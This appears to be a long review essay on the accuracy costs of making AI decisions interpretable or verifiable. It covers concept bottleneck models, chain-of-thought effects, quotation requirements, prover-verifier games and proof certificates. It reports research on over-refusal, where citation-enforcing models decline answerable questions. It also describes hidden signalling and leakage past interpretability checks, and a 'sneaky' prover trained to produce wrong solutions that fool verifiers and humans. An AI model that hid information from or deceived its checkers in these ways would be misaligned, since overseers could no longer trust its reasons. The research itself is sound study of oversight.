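*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier and a concept model on two sets of photos. Both started from the same encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of objects and animals, the unrestricted classifier was right 91.3% of the time and the concept model 82.3%. On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, the figures were 47.3% and 33.6%.

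Tapli and colleagues then used distillation, training the concept model both to give the right answer and to imitate the unrestricted classifier's outputs. This raised its accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365, closing about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365. A better encoder helped more. With the strongest encoder they tried, the best concept model reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for the unrestricted classifier.

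If every relevant reason has a name, a concept model can do much better than an opaque one. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on images of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid only if they meet 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block. The models could abstain, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. The basic concept model decided about 80% of the boards, while an ordinary neural network decided less than 3%.

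This is probably because the concept model learned to check each condition separately, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once from a small set of boards. The comparison favours the concept model, because its training data showed which conditions each board met. But a designer gains labels like these by writing down the reasons for a decision, so it seems fair to count them as a benefit of the approach.

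### Leakage

A small accuracy gap is reassuring only if the concept scores still measure what their names suggest. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the named concepts. This can happen because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. The lending system could learn to score "short credit history" at 0.74 when its unnamed pattern is present and at 0.71 when it is absent. The second part of the system could learn to use that difference, and the decision would then depend on the pattern even though every listed factor had a readable name.

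Tapli and colleagues give an extreme example. They replaced the sensible concepts for ImageNet100 with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs", and one common type of concept model still scored above 85%. In this type, both parts are linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. If the encoder's output for an image x is f(x), and the two parts have weights W₁ and W₂, the result is

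W₂ × (W₁ × f(x)) = (W₂ × W₁) × f(x)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier applied to the encoder's output. With enough concepts, the step in the middle doesn't restrict the classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to prevent this, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. Their more accurate concept models include this step, but they say that distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. The half-point gap with the strongest encoder may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost when a classifier may use only readable reasons.

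Skirzyński and colleagues found a way to detect leakage. They generated images of robots of two invented types, which differ in the shape of certain body parts, and trained concept models to tell the types apart. They then replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.74 became "yes". This changes none of the model's yes-or-no answers about the concepts, so a model that used only those answers should do as well as before. But for models trained on automatically generated concepts or labels, accuracy dropped about as much as when the researchers replaced the scores with the true answers. When they corrected all the concepts in one such model, its accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than guessing.

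*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compared how well concept models identified bird species in real photos with how well they identified the birds' features. One model got the species right 83.2% of the time, but only about 15% of the features it treated as present in a photo matched the human annotations. Another got the species right 77.5% of the time, and about 54% of its features matched. The annotations contain errors and gaps, so the true percentages of correct features may be higher, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models tested on the same birds.

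Panousis and Marcos also showed the features to 50 people and asked them to guess whether the model had identified the image correctly. People trusted models more when the features were right, and tended to trust the more accurate models less. If these people had been checking the models' decisions, they would probably have rejected many correct ones from the model that was best at identifying birds.

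Rationale models have a similar problem. Brinner and Zarrieß describe how a selector can work out the answer itself and signal it to the predictor through what it marks. For example, it could mark commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones. The predictor would then classify the reviews correctly, but readers could not find the reason in the marked text.

### Side channels

Some designers openly add a side channel, which carries unnamed information from the input directly to the part of the model that decides. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that this often brings accuracy close to that of an unrestricted model, even with a poor list of concepts. But the listed concepts are then no longer the whole basis for the decision, and may be only a small part of it.

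Debot and Marra measured how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the decision stayed the same. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts alone were enough to get the right answer.

Much of this reliance was unnecessary. Debot and Marra added a training penalty for decisions that change when the side channel is disabled. In one model that judged from photos whether celebrities looked young, the penalty shifted most of the weight onto named features such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An accuracy gain from a side channel therefore doesn't show that the model needs all the unnamed information it uses.

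In other cases, relying on the side channel was hard to avoid. One task was to add two handwritten digits, where knowing the digits is enough to give the answer. But some models had a simple, readable second part that could only add up weighted concepts, and they were accurate only if they used the side channel.

Debot and Marra illustrate the problem with a rule that applies when exactly one of two conditions is true, which no weighted sum of the two conditions can express. In the lending example, two factors might each be harmless alone but together point to default. So a reason can be hard to state even if every factor has a name, because the permitted format cannot express how the factors combine.

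### Where the losses fall

The accuracy figures for ImageNet100, Places365 and the text tasks are averages over whole test sets. They show that requiring readable reasons often lowers accuracy, but not whether the extra errors occur in cases where the reasons are hard to put into words. The robot experiment comes closest to testing this.

The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and whether the feet are pointed helps determine the robot's type. The training images included only six of these shapes. Skirzyński and colleagues gave one concept model a list with a single entry for whether the feet are pointed or flat. They gave another model a list with a separate entry for each of the six shapes, as if people had written it after looking at the training images. For a robot with one of the other four shapes, the correct answer for all six entries is "no", so the list can't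 express whether its feet are pointed.

About 40% of the test robots had feet like this. The researchers corrected every concept before the final decision, so none of the models' errors could come from misreading the images. The table converts their results into errors per 1,000 robots.

| | Errors in 400 robots with unlisted feet | Errors in the other 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with a general entry for foot shape | 36 (9%) | 42 (7%) | 78 |
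| List with six specific foot shapes | 92 (23%) | 48 (8%) | 140 |

About nine-tenths of the extra errors fell on the robots that the list can't describe, raising their share of all errors from 46% to 66%. With the general entry, the two groups were almost equally easy to classify, so the difference isn't due to these robots being harder. This strongly supports the concentration claim in a setting where the researchers chose what to leave out. It doesn't show how often real lists have gaps this large, and it compares two lists of concepts rather than a restricted model with an unrestricted one. The unrestricted network's overall accuracy was 88%, about two points higher than that of the model with the incomplete list.

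Side channels didn't solve the problem here. In one design that passes extra image information along with the concepts, a separate classifier trained on robots with the unlisted foot shapes could identify those shapes from the model's internal numbers with 99% accuracy. But the model itself had learned only from robots with the six listed shapes and made little use of this information. None of the designs with extra information beat the unrestricted network, even with every concept corrected.

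It is hard to show that something is absent from a text by marking words in it. Carton and colleagues studied a set of Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted personal attacks. On average, people highlighted about 35% of the words in comments that contained an attack, but less than 5% in harmless comments, where there was nothing to point to. The few words they highlighted in harmless comments gave the model barely more information than a blank page would. A moderation system that had to quote its evidence could justify removing a comment much more easily than leaving it up.

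### Adding the concepts that are missing

If a list of concepts has gaps, one remedy is to look for them where the restricted model fails. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, do this by comparing it with an opaque "teacher" model trained on the same task. They start with a large pool of patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity down into separate recurring features. The restricted model begins with almost none of these patterns, and AnyBottle adds more in rounds:

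1. Find the inputs where the restricted model differs most from the teacher.
2. Find the parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the restricted model.
3. Among the patterns active in those parts, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.
4. Retrain the restricted model and repeat.

On a set of photos of everyday objects, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

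AnyBottle matched or beat the teacher on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. Choosing patterns this way helped. The average gap was 0.4 points with about 145 patterns, compared with 2.1 points with about 231 patterns when Stammer and colleagues chose them at random. The scores give every class equal weight, so ignoring rare classes would lower them. But they are averages, and a small gap could hide a group of unusual images on which the restricted model does much worse than its teacher.

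AnyBottle needed 135 patterns to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on a skin-lesion dataset, the hardest one tested. It needed 27 or fewer on three of the easier datasets. Stammer and colleagues attribute the higher number to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. A doctor could check a list of 27 signs much more easily than one of 135.

The method also has limits that more rounds won't remove. It can't add a pattern that isn't in the pool, and if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the restricted model will copy it. Software proposes a name for each pattern only after the selection is finished, by testing what activates it, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the result. In the lending example, AnyBottle might well isolate the pattern that predicts default and add it to the list. But if nobody could find a meaningful name for that pattern, the bank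 still couldn't give the applicant a reason.

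## Does reasoning in words change a language model's answers?

A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so missing concepts are less of a problem for it than for concept models. But writing out a reason may change its answer.

A language model produces text in order, and everything it has already written affects what comes next. If the lending system writes "this applicant has a short credit history" before deciding, that sentence can make it more likely to refuse. A sentence written after the decision can't change it, but can be influenced by it. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer "chain of thought", and many current models have a thinking mode that produces it automatically.

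The reasons people give after a decision are a poor guide to what led to it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often explain their responses with general theories about what would plausibly cause them. A language model's written reasoning can also give a wrong account of what led to its answer, but the reasoning can change the answer even when that account is wrong.

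### Faces and jam

The experiments on models grew out of older findings about people. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed participants a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some participants later described the robber, while others listed American states and capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out of eight photos, and those who had described him did 25 percentage points worse. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* also applies the term to memory for voices and tastes.

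A large replication found the effect again, but it was smaller and depended on timing. In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), describing the robber straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while describing him 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, lowered them by 16. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, noted that in the replications, unlike in the original study, describing the robber made people more likely to say that he wasn't in the line-up but not more likely to pick the wrong man. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* later used different materials and also found fewer correct identifications after a description.

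Describing a face can also help people recognise it later. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw a series of faces, described some immediately and took a memory test after a short break. They recognised a face better if they had described it than if they had counted backwards after seeing it.

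Wilson and Schooler's jam study, *Thinking too much* (1991), is about preferences instead of memory. They compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts much less than students who wrote about something unrelated. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations with the experts' ratings as 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria. Someone might give too much weight to how chunky a jam is because chunkiness is easy to name. They found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses.

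This looks a lot like substitution, but the study is weaker than its fame suggests. Agreement with experts is an odd way to measure whether someone likes a jam. The MIT Press Reader also points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the tastes. Five participants in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

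Follow-up studies disagree about the effects of giving reasons. *Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality* (2008), a study involving Olympic diving, found that people's two sets of ratings matched less well when they had reasoned about either set. But Leisti and Häkkinen's *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* describes a visual task in which reasoning made judgements more stable. *Does reason giving affect political attitudes* found that asking people for reasons before their opinions on six British political issues had very little effect on how stable or polarised those opinions were.

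### The first experiments on models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether chain of thought worsens models' performance on tasks where verbal thinking worsens people's. They expected harm only where the limits that cause the problem in people also apply to models. They gave six tasks to leading models of the time, which are now well out of date, and found clear harm on three.

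In one of these tasks, the model sees strings of letters generated by the hidden rules of an artificial grammar and has to judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People generally do this well, but do worse when they have to put their reasoning into words. In one comparison, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when it answered directly and 62.5% of the time when it reasoned first. A more elaborate reasoning method raised that only to 64.6%. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o and a different model, o1-preview, so reasoning may not account for all of it.

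The second task was to recognise a face among others that fit a similar description, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The table shows the results for four of the models, and results from the third task, learning to classify a list of vehicles.

| Model | Faces, answering directly | Faces, reasoning first | Passes needed to learn the vehicles, answering directly | Passes needed, reasoning first |
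|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

### A rule with exceptions

The vehicle task is the most relevant to justification requirements. A model sorts ten vehicles into two groups and finds out after each guess whether it was right. It repeats the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. One feature predicts the right group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has its own colour, so the model can instead memorise which group each colour belongs to.

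GPT-4o consistently got everything right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it reached about eight out of ten after four or five passes and then stopped improving. It would get that score by following the general rule and getting both exceptions wrong. Liu and colleagues think it probably did this, even though the correct answers from earlier passes were still in its context. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the two mistakes were the exceptions, but it is hard to find another reason for the score to level off there.

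If this is right, a stated rule gave the right answer in the regular cases and nearly all the errors were on the exceptions, much as the concentration claim predicts. However, the exceptions in this task aren't hard to put into words. "The green one was in the first group last time" is a short, accurate reason that a program could check against the record. The model could have written that, but its reasoning apparently tended towards the general rule. A justification requirement could make this better or worse. The right answer would remain available if the checker accepted precedents, but not if it required general rules.

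### Where the human effect did not carry over

Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. In one task, the models judged whether two statements contradict each other, such as "if A, then always B" and "A, but not B". People get worse at this if they first have to explain how both statements could be true. On one set of statements, GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% when it reasoned first. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest score without reasoning, fell from 73% to 68%.

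Another task was to choose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. When one apartment was clearly the best, reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues explain that people in the original study had to rely on memory, while the models had access to every statement. But the original finding that people choose worse after deliberating than after being distracted may not be real. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 participants, in which people who thought about a similar decision chose as well as those the researchers distracted.

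The last task, estimating how far to fill a cup, showed no significant difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to change the tasks to suit models, and that this could explain why some of the effects seen in humans disappeared.

### Switching thinking on and off

Researchers can switch thinking on or off in many newer models without changing anything else, which makes the comparison cleaner. The results vary by task and model.

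Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how models interpret the words "some" and "or". Someone who says "some boys play" usually means that not all of them do, although the sentence is strictly true even if they all play. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the strict reading of "some" or "or" more common. In Qwen3-32B, thinking reduced the share of answers that took the everyday reading of "some" by 51 points. In GPT-5, that share fell by 21 points between minimal and high reasoning effort. Thinking made the strict reading less common in four of the open models, and it had the same effect for "some" in DeepSeek-V4.

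Kou and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model answer immediately. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave "some" its everyday reading 37 points more often after 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and 22 points less often after 1,024. The model seems to have started with the ordinary meaning and abandoned it as the reasoning continued.

Neither reading is simply wrong, so these figures measure a change in answers rather than a loss of accuracy. The change could still matter in practice. If a loan applicant writes "I have repaid some of my debts", a lender would normally want to know that some are still outstanding.

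Thinking also helped with language that is much harder to reduce to a rule. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply means no, but only the context makes this clear. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on a test of figurative language.

Thinking can reduce social bias as well. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to pair words, such as those about careers or family, with names such as "Ben" and "Julia". A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Across fifteen stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.59 with thinking off and 0.18 with it on. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, but these are different models. Reasoning made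 no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

Apsel and Jones expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general, so they also tested words like "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near unpleasant words such as "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. One possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid stereotypes, and reasoning gives a model the chance to apply that norm, while no comparable norm exists for "cause". If so, reasoning moved the answers toward a norm the model can state, which in this case is an improvement.

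Reasoning can make a model less accurate even on tasks with exact rules. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spelling tasks, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on this palindrome task fell from 95.2% to 88.6%, so it made more than twice as many errors. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Larni and colleagues also report that thinking helped DeepSeek-R1-32B on several tasks, but its "non-thinking" setting doesn't stop it from reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

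### Is there a tilt toward formal tasks?

Reasoning improves answers most reliably in formal subjects. Kou and colleagues note that more thinking usually helps with mathematics and code. Gains in logic can be large, as in the rise from 53% to 94% on contradictory statements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models choosing between gambles follow expected value almost perfectly when they reason first, but are inconsistent and sometimes ignore the probabilities when they answer directly. Ku and colleagues note that written reasoning gives a model more information to work from and more computation before it answers. In a long calculation, for instance, it can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

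So a model that always reasons first will probably improve more at mathematics than at recognising faces. This uneven improvement is no reason to do without reasoning, since a requirement that made a model better at mathematics and changed nothing else would do no harm.

There is much weaker evidence that reasoning makes models worse wherever the answer is hard to put into words. That evidence comes mainly from the face and artificial-grammar tasks, on which Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. The results on indirect answers and figurative language count against this claim, and the palindrome results show that reasoning can also hurt performance on a task with an exact rule.

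The results better fit a narrower claim, that reasoning in words can pull a model toward a simple rule when a less tidy consideration points to a different answer. This probably happened with the vehicles, and it happened with "some" and "or" in most of the open models. It resembles substitution, because the model gives a different answer from the one it would have given directly. But the DeepSeek-V4 results show that it isn't inevitable, and a model's training may matter as much as the reasoning.

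None of these studies tests the shift claim directly. A direct test would compare cases that a model decides equally well but finds easier or harder to justify, whereas these studies compare whole tasks, or one kind of word with another. They also record which answer a model gives, not whether it would leave a case undecided if nobody accepted its reason.

### Reasoning that a checker must accept

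In all these experiments, nothing checked the model's reasoning, so the model could ignore a bad argument it had written or give an answer that its reasoning didn't fully support. Under a justification requirement, a checker has to accept the reason as well as the answer. If GPT-4o had written out the general rule for the vehicles and then correctly classified an exception, a checker would have rejected the answer because it contradicted the stated reason. A requirement could therefore push models toward simple rules more strongly than the experiments did.

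A checker may also have only the words to go on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the images when it described faces before choosing one, and it was right 94.8% of the time. *Let's talk about faces* tested people in a position more like that checker's. Two people each had a photo and had to decide, only by talking, whether both showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% below people who could see both photos. The whole loss came from pairs of different people, whom they too often judged to be the same person. The researchers suggest that when one person described a feature, the other tended to agree that their own photo had it too. A checker that did this would be unsound as well as incomplete, because it would accept descriptions that fit the wrong face.

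In other cases, a checker could undo the harm that reasoning causes. If Qwen3.6-27B had to list the letters of a string in both directions, a simple program could compare the two lists and reject most of its mistakes. A model thinking by itself has no such check, and more thinking doesn't necessarily provide one. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with specious numbers influenced four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, about as much as sources with plausible methods did, whether thinking was on or off.

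A designer can also choose when the model writes its justification. The lending system could decide first and look for a reason afterwards, so that the search couldn't distort the decision. Kou and colleagues tried a compromise, taking the answer from the first 128 tokens of reasoning. This recovered the everyday reading of "some" in two small models without making them worse at strictly logical questions. But when the reasons for a decision are hard to articulate, a system that decides first may still find no reason that the checker accepts, or may find one that had nothing to do with the decision. A developer could instead train the model to reason in ways that checkers accept, but this might change how it solves problems as well as how it explains them.

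## What goes unanswered when every answer needs a checkable proof?

A stricter checker accepts fewer wrong answers but is likely to reject more right ones. Requiring a word-for-word quotation is fairly lenient, because most true statements have some text that supports them. A formal proof is about the strictest requirement possible. Most questions people ask a language model have no formally provable answer, and even in mathematics a model may give the right answer without being able to prove it.

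### Answering with a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that had to quote its evidence. The 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model answers a question, then supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. Software restricts the quotation to text that appears on the page, so the model can't misquote it. Human raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

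GopherCite gave good answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that called for an explanation. A separate model, trained on raters' preferences, scored each answer, and GopherCite could withhold the answers with the lowest scores. When it left about a third of the questions unanswered, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% for the factual questions and 80% for the explanations.

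This improvement meant losing many good answers. Out of 100 factual questions, GopherCite would give about 80 good answers if it tried them all, and about 60 if it declined 33. So about 20 of the 33 declined questions would have received a good answer with an adequate quotation. For the explanations, the figure is about 13 out of 33.

An answer that is good in this sense can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found that a real quotation could support an untrue claim. GopherCite also writes its answer before choosing the quotation, so the quotation may not have influenced the answer.

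Most current models rarely misquote, but they often quote too little to fully support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions with relevant sections of medical guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Another model then judged whether the quotations fully supported each claim, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. When a claim had only partial support, this second model also searched the provided sections for the missing evidence.

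| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted supports only the aspirin, not the timing. A hospital that released only fully supported claims would lose 63% of this model's claims. For about three-quarters of those claims, the missing evidence was in text the model had already read. Most of the models did better when the instructions explicitly asked for quotations to support every point.

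Most of what a strict quotation rule would remove in the clinical test would therefore be lost because of incomplete quoting. Developers can partly fix this, for example by adding quotations after the answer is written. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found that systems that add citations to a finished draft cover more of it, but are less precise than those that cite as they write. The clinical test was a favourable case, though, because Zhang and colleagues based every question on the guidelines, so there was nearly always something to quote.

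### Which questions lose their answers

Sometimes the supplied documents point to an answer without stating it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who won the Civil War battle of Philippi. The accompanying document hints at the answer by describing a man who served as a Union general early in the war, but it contains no sentence that a model could quote to support that answer.

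Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two small open models with software that enforced a citation after every claim. A model that failed to produce a valid citation started again, up to three times. If it still failed, it replied that it could not answer from the documents. The models gave this reply about 40% of the time on ASQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, even though the researchers had removed about 350 questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence.

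The effect on accuracy depended on the type of question. The table shows scores out of 100 on biomedical questions. The yes/no scores measure correct classification and the others measure overlap with a reference answer, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Question type | No citations | Citations requested | Citations enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 63.9 |
| A single fact | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.3 |
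| A list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 46.2 |
| A summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

Asking for citations helped with every type of question. Enforcing them helped further with facts and lists, but lowered the score on yes/no questions by 18 points. When citations were requested but not enforced, the models often answered yes/no questions without citing anything. Yeginbergen and colleagues regard the higher score as a failure to cite, since their task requires grounded answers. But enforcement would leave a user who mainly wants the right answer worse off. A "yes" may sum up several findings that no single sentence states, which would make it harder to support with a quotation than a name or a date.

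*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) comes closer to testing the shift claim. Models trained on examples of weighing documents refused 90–100% of the questions that the documents could not answer, but also 1–12% of those that the documents could answer. On average, 12–20% of the documents supported the answer to these wrongly refused questions, compared with 41–43% for the questions the models answered. The wrong refusals therefore fell mainly on questions with little support in the documents. However, the models may also have been more likely to get these questions wrong, so this isn't a clean test.

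How often a model cites a valid source also depends on the medium. In a test reported in *OmniTrace* (2026), researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, to cite a source after each sentence. It cited a valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, but only 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. A rule that required a valid citation would block most answers about video, whether or not the model had understood the video. Some of the citations that passed would also be meaningless. Of 120 audio answers that included a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

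*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models often answered correctly from memory when the supplied text was insufficient. A quotation rule would block these answers along with the guesses. The resulting gaps are hard to interpret because, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a verdict of "insufficient evidence" can mean either that the model abstained or that a validation rule overrode its verdict. A designer who wants to measure what the requirement blocks should record these cases separately.

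### Convincing a weaker checker

Quotations are little use for a mathematics problem, where the grounds for an answer are an argument and not a source. The checker has to follow the argument, and it may be less capable than the system that wrote it. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models for this situation. They used a large model called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier, on school mathematics problems with known answers:

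1. The verifier learns to predict which of the prover's solutions are correct, and gives each one a score.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions that include the new deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

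In the theory behind this method, the helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Among correct solutions, more convincing ones get a higher reward. The prover therefore has no incentive to swap a right answer for a wrong one that is easier to defend. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could be any function, a stable outcome of the game would be one in which the prover is always right and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every wrong one.

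Real models fell well short of this. A prover trained only to be correct solved about 80% of the problems, while one trained in the game solved about 60%. This 20-point loss is the legibility tax. In return, people could check the work more easily than the correctness-only prover's solutions, which they found hard to judge in limited time. As the game training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately, as its mistakes had become subtler.

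Requiring checkable proofs may be worth the lost accuracy if the verifier is good enough. The correctness-only model gets 20% of the problems wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Suppose a perfect verifier checked the model that gives checkable proofs, accepting its 60% of right answers and sending the other 40% of problems to a fallback. The total error rate would be below 20% if the fallback solved more than half of the problems it received. A real verifier would accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so the fallback would need a higher success rate.

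### Solving first and translating afterwards

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by separating the job of solving a problem from the job of making the solution checkable. A solver is trained only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and is penalized if it changes the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained on both jobs at once, in a version of the original prover-verifier game, was right 22.3% of the time.

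This comparison may overstate the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee note that the jointly trained model wrote its proofs without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. All the solvers and translators also started from Llama 2, an old and weak model that solved 9.6% of the problems before training.

The verifier may also reject a translation that keeps the right answer. Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers, and their main results do not include the share of correct translations that the verifier accepts. That share determines how many questions go unanswered. If the verifier accepted 80% of correct translations, the system would supply an accepted right answer to about 46% of the problems. If it accepted less than 39%, the system would do worse than the jointly trained model, assuming that the verifier accepted all of that model's right answers.

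The method also works only when there are steps to translate. A solution to a mathematics problem already contains steps that lead to the answer, even if they are badly presented. The lending system's unnamed pattern contains no such steps, so a translator would have to leave the application undecided or make up a reason.

### Certificates for language-model systems

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely. The computer's owner publishes safety rules, and the stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys them. A small checker confirms the proof before the program runs, so the owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or know how the stranger found the proof. The travel agent that had to prove its purchases complied with a contract works on the same principle.

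*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to the software around a language model. Its certificates are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They can establish that the evidence against an answer stays below a set limit, or that an agent's action meets its written conditions, but not that a diagnosis is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world. They also rely on certain unproven judgements by people or models, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing and whether a passage supports a claim.

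In Koomullil's example, a medical system recommends a drug and reports 95% support for its claims. One of those claims is that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, but the drug label the system retrieved contradicts it. A certificate that counts evidence for and against a claim would block the recommendation. The system could then release the largest set of claims it can certify and log the ones it dropped. This loses less than refusing the whole question, but if a dropped claim is a warning, the reader may be worse off with the rest of the answer than with no answer.

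Koomullil tested this kind of certificate by inserting contradictions into a public set of questions. The certificate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers, while a simpler method based on text similarity blocked 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many. These are good results for soundness and completeness. However, Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds of the experiment, and real contradictions may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

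Another certificate requires that changing a text's meaning affect a search system's numerical representation of it more than changing only its wording does. Long paragraphs met this requirement 98–100% of the time, but short queries chosen to be difficult met it only 20–30% of the time. A system that needed this certificate before answering would leave most of those short queries unanswered, possibly including many for which the search had found the right documents.

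A third certificate checked an agent's actions on a computer's files. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, and blocked no harmless ones. The other unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, even though the proof checker worked correctly.

### Translating ordinary language into logic

A proof checker works only on statements in its own formal language, so someone has to translate the question first. *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard even in mathematics. Written proofs leave the reader to fill in many details, such as whether *x* is a whole number or what "for *x* sufficiently large" means. A translator who fills one in wrongly often gets no error message, and the result may be a valid formal statement with a different meaning.

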